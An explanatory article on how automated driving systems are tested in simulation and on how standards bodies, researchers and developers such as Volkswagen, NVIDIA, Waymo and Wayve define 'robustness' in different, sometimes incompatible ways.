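# Assessing the robustness of self-driving AI in simulation, and why developers disagree about what robustness means

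## How automated driving systems are tested in simulation

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated limits, without a person supervising. The task includes steering, accelerating, decelerating and signalling, according to a UN News (2026) report on a new United Nations regulation for such vehicles. Lane keeping and adaptive cruise control perform part of this task but leave a human driver responsible, so a car with only these features does not have an ADS.

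Before an automated driving system (ADS) carries passengers, its developer needs to know how it behaves in traffic, including in situations that are too rare to wait for and too dangerous to stage. Developers do much of this testing in simulation, where a computer generates a street, other road users and the signals that the car's sensors would produce, and the driving software responds as if it were installed in a real car. The tests usually assess whether the system is robust, which roughly means that it keeps driving safely when conditions change, though developers and regulators disagree about exactly what the word covers. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads.

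### The system under test

Most descriptions of an ADS divide the work into sensing, planning and acting. A modular system gives each job to a separate program. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lou, Deng and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual chain. A perception module takes in camera images, GPS signals and lidar point clouds (three-dimensional measurements made with lasers) and detects the objects around the car. A prediction module estimates where those objects will move. A planning module chooses a path, and a control module turns the path into a steering angle and a braking force. Engineers interviewed for the paper said that perception and prediction rely heavily on neural networks, while planning and control are mostly conventional rule-based code.

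In an end-to-end system, a single trained network maps sensor data directly to driving actions. Developers can train it to imitate human drivers by showing it what they did in response to each camera image. They can also train it by trial and error, rewarding progress and penalizing collisions.

When a modular system hits a simulated pedestrian, the tester can check whether the perception module's output included a pedestrian. If it did, the fault lies in a later module. Chakra (2022) warns in *Exiting the Simulation* that a slight perception error can lead to a catastrophic planning failure. An end-to-end network may not output a list of detected objects, which leaves the tester little to judge except the driving.

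The same simulated test can be used on both modular and end-to-end driving systems. In 2022, 69% of the 100 practitioners Lou and colleagues surveyed worked on modular systems and 31% on end-to-end ones. Their interviewees distrusted end-to-end designs because they thought these handled complicated traffic and situations outside the training data badly. Chakra saw more promise in end-to-end designs because a single network can improve the driving as a whole, rather than intermediate goals that engineers picked by hand, such as finding lane lines.

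Every ADS also has an operational design domain (ODD): the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its developer designed it. A system that only parks cars in a garage has a very narrow ODD. The European Commission uses the term this way in its rules, which define automated valet parking as a parking function that works within an ODD. Testers use the ODD to decide what to test. They don't need to know how the parking system handles a motorway, but any failure within the ODD counts against it.

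### From a described situation to a concrete scenario

Testers describe traffic situations as scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping off the curb and crossing the street in front of the car. Engineers, lawyers and regulators can all discuss this description, but a computer cannot simulate it because it doesn't specify how fast the car and pedestrian are moving or how far apart they are.

Engineers next choose the quantities that matter and give each a range. Three are enough here: the car's speed (30 to 60 km/h), the pedestrian's walking speed (0.8 to 2.0 meters per second) and the starting distance, which is the car's distance from the crossing when the pedestrian steps off the curb (15 to 60 meters). The ODD helps to set the ranges, since a system limited to 60 km/h does not need to be tested at 90 km/h. Engineers call the verbal description a functional scenario and the version with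 ranges a logical scenario.

Choosing one value from each range gives a concrete scenario. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018), which set out these levels, notes that only concrete scenarios can become test cases that a driving system can execute. One car manufacturer has used logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system, according to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025).

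Suppose a car is traveling at 50 km/h and is 25 meters from a crossing when a pedestrian steps off the curb at 1 meter per second. If the car does not brake, it reaches the crossing after 1.8 seconds, when the pedestrian is 1.8 meters from the curb and in the middle of the lane. Hard braking on a dry road, at about 7 meters per second squared, stops a car from 50 km/h in just under 14 meters. That leaves 11 meters, or 0.8 seconds, for the system to detect the pedestrian and start braking. At 60 km/h, with everything else the same, it has 0.3 seconds. A system that needs half a second therefore stops in time at 50 km/h but not at 60 km/h, although both concrete scenarios have the same verbal description.

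The number of concrete scenarios grows quickly. Steps of 10 km/h, 0.2 meters per second and 5 meters turn the three ranges into 280 combinations. A single test on a driving simulator can take several minutes (Naziri and Stocco, 2025, *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*). At three minutes each, the 280 tests take 14 hours. Adding two parameters with ten values each, such as the time of day and the amount of rain, would increase that to 58 days on one machine. Finer steps would add more scenarios. Testers therefore have to choose which scenarios to run, and methods for finding the ones most likely to end in a crash have become a research field of their own.

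### One closed-loop test, step by step

In closed-loop simulation, the system's actions change what happens next. Much published research uses CARLA for this, an open-source simulator of city driving that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues built on a video-game engine (*CARLA*, 2017). It began with 18 combinations of weather and light and two small towns with a total of 4.3 kilometers of road. Later versions have more towns, roads and conditions. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which runs tests in six CARLA towns, describes the simulator as a standard research platform that industry also uses. Its developers are still extending it. In *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*, a post on the project's site, @MattRoweEAIF (2025) announced a link to an NVIDIA model that restyles simulated images from a text prompt, for example with different weather or lighting.

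CARLA consists of two programs, a server that runs the simulated world and a client that connects the driving system to it.

The tester writes the concrete scenario into a file. The file specifies the starting position and speed of every vehicle and pedestrian, and the route the car under test should follow. The server then loads the town, sets the weather and places the vehicles and pedestrians at their starting points.

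The server then produces sensor data. It renders the street from each camera on the car, using the height, angle and field of view the tester specified. It can also supply data that no real camera provides, such as the exact distance to every point in the image or a label for every pixel ("road", "pedestrian"). A tester can use this data to give a system perfect perception and check whether its planning still fails.

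The driving system receives the data and returns an action. In the original CARLA experiments this was three numbers: steering, throttle and brake.

The server then computes how the car moves in response, moves the pedestrian one step further, and lets the other traffic react. CARLA's cars are programmed with simple rules to keep to their lanes, obey traffic lights and avoid collisions. The server then renders new images from the car's new position, and the cycle starts again. With a time step of 0.05 seconds, a setting that appears in CARLA's *Foundations*, the 1.8 seconds before a possible collision contain 36 cycles.

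In CARLA's synchronous mode, the server waits for the client before each step. The developers recommend this mode for testing because otherwise the server runs as fast as it can, and a slow client loses data or mixes it up. But the simulated clock stops while the driving software computes, so if a system needs 0.3 seconds to process an image, the test leaves out that delay unless the tester deliberately adds it. On the road at 60 km/h, the delay would use up the entire margin in the example above.

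While the test runs, the simulator logs the position of every vehicle and pedestrian, the state of the traffic lights, and the weather, in enough detail to replay the run later. A one-hour log with 100 vehicles takes up about 200 megabytes. Separate measurements cover collisions and how much of the car strayed onto the sidewalk or into the oncoming lane.

Finally, testers decide whether the car passed, which takes criteria as well as the log. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) follows an industry safety standard, ISO/PAS 21448, in defining a test case as a scenario plus criteria for passing and failing. Someone has to choose those criteria. For the pedestrian crossing, "no contact" is the obvious one, but a tester might also require a gap of at least a meter, or forbid braking so hard that the car behind would run into the back. Dosovitskiy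 and colleagues counted a run as a success if the car reached its destination within a time limit, even if it ignored speed limits and traffic lights. That was reasonable for comparing early research systems, but a regulator could not use it. One pass also proves little because, as Naziri and Stocco note, the same system may act slightly differently when the scenario is repeated.

### Why replaying a recording is a weaker test

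Developers also have many recordings of real drives, and a tester can feed these to the driving software and compare its output with what the original driver did. However, the software's output can't change the recording. If the recorded driver in the pedestrian example braked after half a second and the software would wait a full second, the replayed images still show the car slowing down in time. The tester sees a half-second disagreement with the driver, whereas in closed-loop simulation the car reaches the crossing at about 22 km/h with the pedestrian still in front of it.

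Some simulators rebuild a recorded scene in three dimensions so that the car can leave the path it originally took. But the original cameras didn't record hidden areas, such as the space behind a parked van, and the simulated images break down when the new route differs too much from the real one. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, gives this as a reason for building its World Model, a generative model that produces the missing camera and lidar data. The model can also generate scenes that the fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Using generated data raises the concern that a system may behave differently on the road than it did in the simulator, a difference researchers call the reality gap.

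### Why road miles are not enough

The simplest way to show that a car drives safely would be to drive it a long way and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far it would have to go. They started from the death rate for human drivers, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles on US roads in 2013.

Their simplest case assumes that the test cars never cause or suffer a fatal crash. If the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is no higher than F, the tester must drive until that chance has shrunk to 1 − C, which gives

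n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F).

To show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is below the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would still have a 5% chance of doing so. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

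The figure is a minimum. It treats every mile as equally risky and the system as unchanging, and it allows no deaths at all. With a single death during the test, the more general form of the same formula raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Harder questions cost far more, as Kalra and Paddock's results show (all at 95% confidence):

| What the miles have to show | For deaths | For reported injuries |
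|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The system's own rate, to within 20%, if it is about the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

A decade later, one fleet, Waymo's, has driven nearly the distance in the first row. The company counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a statistically significant difference. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a significant result on deaths, and it does not report them as a separate category.

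Even the injury result came only after the cars were carrying passengers on the road, so it cannot help a developer decide whether to release next month's software. It also combines many software versions, because each version drove too few miles to be assessed separately. It covers almost no driving in snow, since the cities in the comparison get very little.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. No road test could have produced these results in a reasonable time. But because the method uses only crashes that people had, it leaves out situations that people handle easily and software does not.

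It is hard to say exactly how much of their testing developers now do in simulation. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) calls simulation essential for both training and testing, and describes large models that create detailed worlds and smaller ones that need less computing power and run tests in bulk. In February 2026 Waymo reported "billions" of virtual miles and nearly 200 million driverless miles on the road, or at least ten simulated miles for every real one. This ratio doesn't show how Waymo divides its testing effort, because a simulated mile may consist of one carefully chosen near-collision, while most road miles are uneventful.

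## Stating what robustness means before testing it

A simulated run counts as evidence of robustness only once the tester has defined robustness. Suppose a car approaches a crossing as a pedestrian steps out, and the tester requires the car to stay at least 1.0 meter away from the pedestrian. On a clean run, the smallest gap is 1.4 meters. The tester then repeats the run with simulated dirt on the front camera's lens and nothing else changed, and the smallest gap is 0.6 meters. These numbers and the variations on them below are invented.

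One engineer could call the system robust because the car hit nobody, even with a dirty camera, while a colleague could call it fragile because a little dirt was enough to make the car break the rule. They agree on what happened in both runs and disagree only about what "robust" means. Researchers disagree about this too. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) summarizes 380 papers on robust AI and concludes that the notion is ill-defined.

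### Four things to fix

"Robust" is an incomplete description, as "taller" is without "than". In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) name four things that complete it. The target is what must stay stable, such as the car's distance from a pedestrian. The modifier is what the tester changes, such as the amount of dirt on the camera lens. The domain is the range of those changes, such as from a clean lens to one with a tenth of its surface covered. The tolerance is how much the target may change.

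This "domain" covers only what the tester is varying. It differs from the operational design domain (ODD) and may extend beyond it.

Freiesleben and Grote also give the definition as a formula. Write T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance. The target is robust if

distance(T, T with M set to m) ≤ α, for every m in D.

In the example, dirt changed the smallest gap by 0.8 meters. The system passes for this amount of dirt if the tolerance is 1.0 meter, but fails if it is 0.5 meters. Neither result depends on the 1.0-meter rule, because the rule is a fixed limit and the formula measures change from the clean run. A tester who wants the result to depend on the rule could set the tolerance at 0.4 meters, the margin by which the clean run's gap exceeded the limit. The formula also counts change in both directions, so if dirt made the car more cautious and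 the gap grew to 2.6 meters, that would count as a change of 1.2 meters. A tester who cares only about losses can count only those, and the tolerance is then the largest loss of performance that still counts as robust.

The words "for every m" mean that one bad case anywhere in the range breaks robustness, however unlikely it is. A smear that occurs once in a million drives counts as much as ordinary road dust, unless the tester leaves it out of the range. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with estimates of uncertainty, which weight each case by its probability.

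The phrase "set to m" also means that the tester has to change only the modifier. This is easy in a simulator but hard on a road, where the lens tends to be dirty on the same days the asphalt is wet. Simulated runs also vary a little, so a careful tester would run the clean and dirty versions several times each before attributing the whole 0.8 meters to the dirt.

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, use the term "robustness claim" for an explicit statement that a named system will keep up a stated behavior under stated conditions, with criteria for deciding whether it did. Two such claims about the same car might look like this:

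| | Claim about the gap | Claim about contact |
|---|---|---|
| What must stay stable | Distance to the pedestrian | Absence of a collision |
| Against which changes | Dirt on the front camera lens | Dirt on the front camera lens |
| In which range | Up to a tenth of the lens covered | Up to a tenth of the lens covered |
| Within what tolerance | Never less than 1.0 meter | No contact in any run |

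If the simulated dirt covered less than a tenth of the lens, the dirty run refutes the claim about the gap. It is consistent with the claim about contact but does not prove it, since a slightly different smear might still cause a collision.

### Robustness of what, and to what

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem to two questions an assessor can ask: robustness of what, and robustness to what? The paper is about the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust but does not set metrics or thresholds for robustness.

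Stating what should be robust means choosing which kinds of error to tolerate. Tamponi and colleagues compare a video filter for children with a shoplifting detector. The filter should block some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through, while a shop may accept false alarms if the detector catches most thieves. A driving system faces the same trade-off between missing a pedestrian and braking for a shadow. If the gap is the only target, a car that makes an emergency stop at every smudge on its lens will look extremely robust. To detect this problem, the tester needs a second target, such as progress along the route or the number of needless stops.

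Even very similar systems can need entirely different tests, depending on what they should be robust to. Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical studies that used the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in images. In the kidney cancer study, researchers attacked the network with six methods for deliberately corrupting images. In the tuberculosis study, researchers trained the network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both groups measured how well the network separated positive from negative cases before and after the change. Tamponi and colleagues count both comparisons as tests of robustness, but a hospital worried about a new patient population would learn little from the kidney study.

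Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* that fog and heavy rain matter for a driverless regional train but hardly at all for a vehicle that stays inside a factory. They consider it impractical to measure a system's overall robustness. In their method, engineers break robustness down into specific conditions until each one has a requirement that is either met or not.

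### "Under any circumstances"

The best-known official definition of robustness does not specify which conditions a system must withstand. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define robustness as an AI system's capacity to keep performing at the same level "under any circumstances" in *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), the first part of their joint series on neural networks. A note explains that the circumstances may include hardware failure as well as unusual input data. A related standard on software quality, as quoted on the software-quality website arc42, uses "functional correctness" instead of "performance", which avoids confusion because software engineers often use "performance" to mean speed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*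 (2024) lists the 2021 document as additional guidance, so carmakers also encounter it there.

No test can establish that a system meets this definition, because a test covers a finite number of cases and the definition covers all of them. The second part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), gives the number of possible color images with n pixels as 256 to the power of 3n. For a tiny image of 100 by 100 pixels, that number has more than 72,000 digits. Most of these images are static that no camera would record, but a tester who excludes them is no longer testing "any circumstances" and has begun to define a range.

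More testing would not show that a system is robust in all conditions, because every system fails in some, such as when paint covers its camera. Freiesleben and Grote use the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning to argue that any model's performance drops under some conditions, so it generally makes little sense to define robustness over all possible conditions.

A mathematical proof can establish more than a test can, but only for the inputs it covers. ISO/IEC's 2023 document distinguishes demonstrating robustness, which can be done with statistics, from proving it, which requires formal analysis of the network. For example, an engineer might prove that a network still recognizes the car in one photograph when the photograph is rotated by any angle up to 5 degrees. This guarantee is local, meaning that it doesn't extend to other photographs. A global guarantee covers all permitted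 inputs, and is easier to state when each input has a meaning, as in an aircraft collision-avoidance system, than when the inputs are pixels.

The later documents in effect narrow the definition. The 2023 part calls robustness inseparable from the domain in which a network operates. A draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), repeats "under any circumstances" but then requires the assessor to document the intended domain and the kind of robustness in question, and to document a threshold before the assessment. It separates rare conditions inside the intended domain from conditions outside it. For a speech recognizer built for the German of Germany, background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside. If a car's ODD includes rain but no snow, a failure in a cloudburst counts against the system,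 while a failure in a blizzard shows the operator what would happen if the car left its ODD.

Engineers and researchers use "robust" in at least six narrower ways, and the pedestrian example gives a different result under each.

### Resistance to deliberate attack

An attacker changes the input on purpose to cause an error. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, cites the standard example of a small sticker on a stop sign that leads a network to classify it as a speed limit sign. The usual definition starts from one image x and the network's output f(x). The network is robust at x if

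f(x′) = f(x), for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε.

Tocchetti and colleagues list several ways to measure the distance between the original image and the altered one, including the number of pixels that changed, the largest change to any single pixel, and the straight-line distance between the two images when each is treated as a list of numbers. A sticker changes a few pixels a lot, while faint noise changes all of them a little, so a network can resist one but not the other. The assessor also needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows and can do.

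The formula concerns one image, but a drive is a sequence in which each action changes the next image. One wrong output lasting a twentieth of a second may do no harm, while a small steering error in every frame may put the car in the wrong lane. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft has a separate property for such sequences, called reachability, which is whether the system, acting on its own outputs, can end up in a given set of states. Here the set would be every state in which the gap is under 1.0 meter. According to the draft, sampling can miss sequences that lead there.

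The car's failure in the dirty-lens run is also evidence about attacks, even though nobody designed the dirt to cause a failure. If an attacker could smear the same dirt on the lens, the tester has already found an attack that works. If the car had passed, the tester would have learned almost nothing about attacks, because the run covered only one pattern of dirt and an attacker would look for the worst one.

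### Stability under natural disturbances

Rain, glare, sensor noise and dirt disturb a system without anyone intending it. Tocchetti and colleagues mention a case in which Tesla's driving software took the moon for a yellow traffic light. To test for this kind of robustness, the tester compares a score S with and without the disturbance:

S(clean) − S(disturbed) ≤ τ,

where τ is the tolerance. ISO/IEC's draft uses this test of "performance drop" and fixes the threshold in advance. That order matters, because a tester who has already seen a drop of 0.8 meters can always find a reason for a tolerance of 0.9.

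The pedestrian example fits this meaning best. The smear reduces the gap by 0.8 meters, and the disturbed run breaks the 1.0-meter rule. The system is therefore not robust to this smear at this crossing if the tolerance is less than 0.8 meters. The two runs don't show how much dirt it takes to break the rule, but a tester could find out by adding dirt in steps until the gap falls below 1.0 meter. The runs also don't cover rain, or rain on a dirty lens. ISO/IEC's draft requires testers to examine disturbances separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations, since two that are harmless alone may cause harm together.

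### Performance under distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. Many researchers treat this as the same thing as natural disturbance, including Tamponi and colleagues. It helps to keep them apart, because the comparison is different. In a disturbance test, the tester compares one scene with a spoiled copy of itself. For a distribution shift, the comparison is between averages over two whole populations of scenes:

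average of S over P − average of S over Q ≤ τ,

where P is the mix of situations in the training data and Q is the mix in use.

A shift can lower performance even if no single scene is new. Suppose a car breaks the gap rule in 0.1% of daytime encounters with pedestrians and 1% of nighttime ones. If a tenth of its encounters happen at night, it breaks the rule in 0.19% of all encounters. If it moves to a city where half of them happen at night, the rate rises to 0.55%, almost three times as high, although the software and the kinds of scene are the same.

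Other shifts change what a scene means. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a model trained on COVID-19 symptoms from 2020 and used in 2022, when the symptoms were different. They also discuss shifts that a model itself causes. The equivalent in traffic would be pedestrians stepping out more boldly once they learn that driverless cars always stop.

Two runs provide very little evidence about any of this, because they cover at most one scene from each population and an average needs many. The tester also has to know what was in the training data. If it included many images from dirty lenses, the dirty run involves no shift, and the failure shows that the system is bad at something it had plenty of chances to learn.

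### Tolerance of component faults

Systems engineers used the word long before neural networks became common. ATIS's *system robustness*, an entry in a telecommunications glossary, defines it as the ability of a system to continue to function despite faults in its parts, and adds that performance may be lower until someone corrects the fault. Another engineering definition, which SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* credits to a 2010 publication by ISO, IEC and the engineering association IEEE, covers invalid inputs and stressful environments instead and requires the system to function correctly. As a condition, fault tolerance reads:

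for every fault k on the list, the system with fault k still meets requirement R(k).

The robustness requirement can depend on the fault. An engineer may require normal driving after one of five cameras fails, but only a controlled stop after the main computer fails.

Whether a dirty lens counts as a fault is a matter of convention, since the camera still works and sends the image it captures. If the engineer counts it as one, the result depends on R(k). The car passed the dirty run with 0.6 meters to spare if R(k) is "avoid contact", and the ATIS note allows its reduced performance, but it failed if R(k) is the ordinary gap rule. Either way, the tester hasn't learned what happens when the camera goes black, when it freezes and keeps sending an old image, or when the lidar fails at the same moment. A frozen image may be the worst of these, because it still looks like a normal street.

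### Consistency across small changes to a scenario

A tester may also leave the sensors alone and alter the traffic. The pedestrian starts a tenth of a second later, or the car drives 1 km/h faster, and a robust system should behave in much the same way. Writing g(s) for the smallest gap in concrete scenario s, the condition is

|g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ α, whenever s and s′ differ by at most ε.

Hornischer proves that a requirement of the form "a small change must never turn a pass into a fail" is too strong. In the earlier example, a system that needed half a second to react stopped in time at 50 km/h but not at 60. If the speed rises in steps of 0.1 km/h and no step may change the result, then a pass at 50 means a pass at 50.1, therefore at 50.2, and so on up to 60, where the system in fact fails. Whenever a chain of small steps connects all the scenarios, only a system that passes all of them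 or fails all of them can meet the requirement.

Hornischer considers two possible solutions. The first lets the permitted step shrink near the boundary between passing and failing. But then nearly every ordinary neural network counts as robust, however badly trained, because the step can shrink to nothing. The second, which Hornischer finds more promising, requires that most nearby cases, say 70%, give the same result, with closer cases counting for more.

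For driving, a simpler remedy is to apply the condition to the gap itself, as in the formula above. If each extra 1 km/h reduces the gap by at most 0.1 meters, the gap can shrink from 1.4 meters at 50 km/h to 1.0 meter at 54 km/h and fall below the limit at higher speeds. The system is still consistent everywhere, and the tester knows where it stops being acceptable. A sudden jump, such as from 1.4 meters at 52 km/h to a collision at 53, would be more worrying because it would suggest that the network treats two nearly identical situations as different.

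The pedestrian example contributes nothing here. Both runs used the same concrete scenario and differed only in the lens.

### The signed safety margin of temporal logic

Engineers who check software mathematically often write requirements in temporal logic, a formal language with words such as "always" and "eventually". The gap rule becomes "always, the gap is at least 1.0 meter". A run either satisfies this or violates it, and the margin, usually written ρ, records by how much:

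ρ = the minimum, over all times t in the run, of (gap at time t − 1.0 m).

The margin is positive if the run satisfied the rule and negative if the run broke it. The clean run has a margin of 1.4 − 1.0 = +0.4 meters, and the dirty run has a margin of 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 meters.

Fixed rules determine the margin of a longer requirement. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, because the requirement must hold even at the worst moment, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. Suppose the tester adds "and eventually, within ten seconds, the car reaches 2 meters per second", so that the car can't satisfy the rule by staying put. If its top speed in that time is 5 meters per second, the margin for this part is +3, and the margin for the whole is 0.4, the smaller of 0.4 and 3. That calculation compares meters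 with meters per second, so the result depends on the units unless the engineer first puts both parts on a common scale.

Temporal logicians call this margin "robustness" because the car still satisfies the rule if something shifts the gap by less than 0.4 meters at every moment of the clean run. But the engineer can calculate the margin from that single run without introducing any disturbance, so it doesn't show how large a shift a real disturbance would cause. The dirt shifted the gap by 0.8 meters. A developer could therefore correctly report positive robustness for the clean run of a system that broke the rule as soon as its lens got dirty.

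### Accuracy, reliability, resilience and safety

Several neighboring words get mixed up with robustness, and the mix-ups affect what an assessor concludes.

Accuracy is how often a system's outputs are correct, while robustness concerns how those outputs change when conditions do, so a system can be stable and still perform badly. A car that leaves a pedestrian 0.5 meters of clearance on both the clean run and the dirty one has a performance drop of zero. It passes Freiesleben and Grote's formula with any tolerance, even though it breaks the clearance rule both times. They accept this consequence because they treat robustness as relative to a starting point, and they consider it worth analyzing only in a model that already works well under ordinary conditions. Owotogbe and colleagues avoid the problem by defining robustness as maintaining *acceptable* behavior, so the same car fails their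 definition. An assessor who reads "robust" in a developer's report needs to know which definition the developer used, or at least to see the clean score next to the drop.

*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, a paper on distribution shift, goes further and criticizes any use of accuracy scores to measure robustness as lacking theoretical justification.

Reliability means working without failure over time under stated conditions. A tester measures it by repeating the clean-lens run a thousand times and counting the failures, and tests robustness by dirtying the lens. The boundary between the two depends partly on how the terms are classified, since ISO/IEC's quality model for AI lists robustness as one component of reliability. The test results can still differ, because a car might keep its distance in all thousand clean-lens runs and fail in every run with a dirty lens.

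Resilience allows the system to adapt. A draft standard from ISO/IEC (2024) defines it as the ability to provide the required capability when faced with adversity, and notes that adversity may change what is required. Suppose the car notices the dirt, slows to 20 km/h, washes the lens and speeds up again. If the target is speed, the car was resilient because it recovered, but it was not robust because it slowed down so much. ISO/IEC's draft on neural networks makes this distinction less clear by also counting organizational measures as a way to achieve robustness, such as detecting a disturbance and handing control to an operator. Some automated driving systems can ask a person in the car to take over, while a car without such a person has to bring itself to a safe stop.

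Safety means avoiding harm, and a car can have either safety or robustness without the other. The car that always leaves half a meter of clearance is stable but dangerous. Another car might stay in the depot until someone cleans its lens. A little dirt then cuts the share of the route it completes from 100% to zero, the largest drop the measure allows, but puts no pedestrian at risk.

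## Why developers work with different meanings

Volkswagen's software company, CARIAD, has published a definition of robustness that covers several of the six meanings. *Helping self-driving cars become reliable chauffeurs* (2022) defines robustness as the functional stability of a system under perturbation, and compares it to a person driving through fog, who slows down but still drives well. CARIAD's examples include fog and a dirty camera lens, which are natural disturbances, and a slightly misaligned sensor, which is closer to a component fault. Another is changing a couple of pixels in an image, which is typical of research on attacks, although CARIAD doesn't mention an attacker. Volkswagen Group's *Training AI to make autonomous driving reliable in every situation* repeats the definition and adds a damaged sensor to the examples. An engineer who tested only fog and another who tested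 only broken sensors could both correctly say that they had followed Volkswagen's definition.

CARIAD distinguishes robustness from safety. In its view, a neural network is never safe or unsafe by itself, because its errors don't directly endanger anyone. How robust the network has to be depends on the driving situation and on the safety goals for the whole function. For example, a network may be good enough if it fails to recognize a pedestrian for 5 milliseconds, but not if it fails for 10 seconds.

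### What other developers write

NVIDIA sells computers and software for automated driving to carmakers. Its safety report mostly uses "robustness" for trained modules coping with rare or varied situations. NVIDIA wants to simulate these situations and add them to the training data. This meaning is closest to robustness under distribution shift. The report puts component faults under functional safety, where it uses the words "redundancy" and "resilience", and puts attacks under cybersecurity. The industry has a separate standard for each: ISO 26262 for faults, ISO 21448 for hazards in a system working as designed, and ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity. Volkswagen would therefore use "robustness" for coping with a damaged sensor, while NVIDIA would use "resilience".

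In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues give each requirement its own target instead of defining robustness. In one example, an emergency braking system must pass every variation of a standard crash-test scenario. In another, the car is allowed to brake hard for no reason at high speed once in 10,000 hours. A single failure violates the first requirement, as in Freiesleben and Grote's formula. The second limits how often failures can happen, so a rare one can be acceptable.

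A low failure rate can hide a serious weakness. Topan and colleagues cite an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, in which a system is safer than human drivers overall but has most of its crashes with pedestrians in high-visibility vests. A tester who varied the pedestrian's clothing and required the system to pass every time would find the problem. NVIDIA's engineers make similar changes to recorded drives, for example by shifting the timing of a crossing vehicle or inserting a vehicle that blocks the view. This would test consistency across small changes to a scenario, but the engineers call it "scenario perturbation".

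Wayve, a British company that sells carmakers an end-to-end driving system, stresses generalization, meaning that one model learns from data collected around the world and then drives anywhere (Wayve, 2025). Its engineers have tested how the model handles distribution shift by trying it in cities missing from the training data, such as Varese in Italy and Minato in Japan, according to slides by Simone Fabris. But the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International uses "robustness testing" more narrowly in a report on GAIA-3, Wayve's model for generating test scenes. There the term means making controlled changes to how a scene looks.

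Waymo's public statements focus on risk. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes a safety board and a steering committee that help keep the remaining risk in line with preset targets when the cars enter a new area. The paper uses "robust" to describe the company's decision that the cars are ready. Waymo says its simulated tornadoes and elephants serve as "a more rigorous safety benchmark".

Waymo's collision tests also use a different baseline from a test of performance drop. Waymo (2022) put its software through conflicts such as a pedestrian breaking out of a group into the car's path, then compared the results with those of NIEON, a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. The car with the dirty lens lost clearance but hit nobody, so it could fail a test of performance drop and still do well in Waymo's comparison, which is based on collisions and serious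 injuries.

### What studies of practitioners measured

Companies write such pages for customers and the public, and their engineers may use the word differently at work. Three studies asked people in the field about testing: *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), and *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues).

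| Study | Participants | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 21 practitioners at one carmaker | Workshops, ending with verdicts on 17 research papers |
| Liao and colleagues | 100 practitioners and researchers in eight countries | Survey of 107 questions, with follow-up questions for some |
| Habibullah and colleagues | 19 practitioners at five companies | Seven group interviews, December 2021 to April 2022 |

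None of the three set out to measure disagreement about the word "robustness". The carmaker in Song and colleagues' study is unnamed but evidently Volvo Cars, where two of the four authors work. Four practitioners there proposed 12 open questions about testing, none of which contains the word "robustness". Five practitioners then rated the questions from 1 to 5. Two questions tied for the highest average, 4.40: how a system's architecture affects the way to test it, and how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete. How to show that a simulator is credible came next, at 4.20. With five raters, one person changing one answer by one point moves an average by 0.20, so the order at the top means little. The two lowest-rated questions, both about how many scenarios are enough, averaged 2.80 each, which is a more substantial gap.

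Liao and colleagues sent 5,200 emails and received 206 responses, many incomplete. They kept 90 and added 10 from a pilot. Since 59% of participants worked at research institutes, the results reflect researchers more than carmakers.

In the interviews by Habibullah and colleagues, robustness came up together with reliability, as part of a broader theme that 8 of the 19 participants discussed. The researchers recruited participants through the Swedish car industry and their own contacts. The engineer Håkan Sivencrona co-wrote both this study and the Volvo one, so the two are not fully independent views of the industry.

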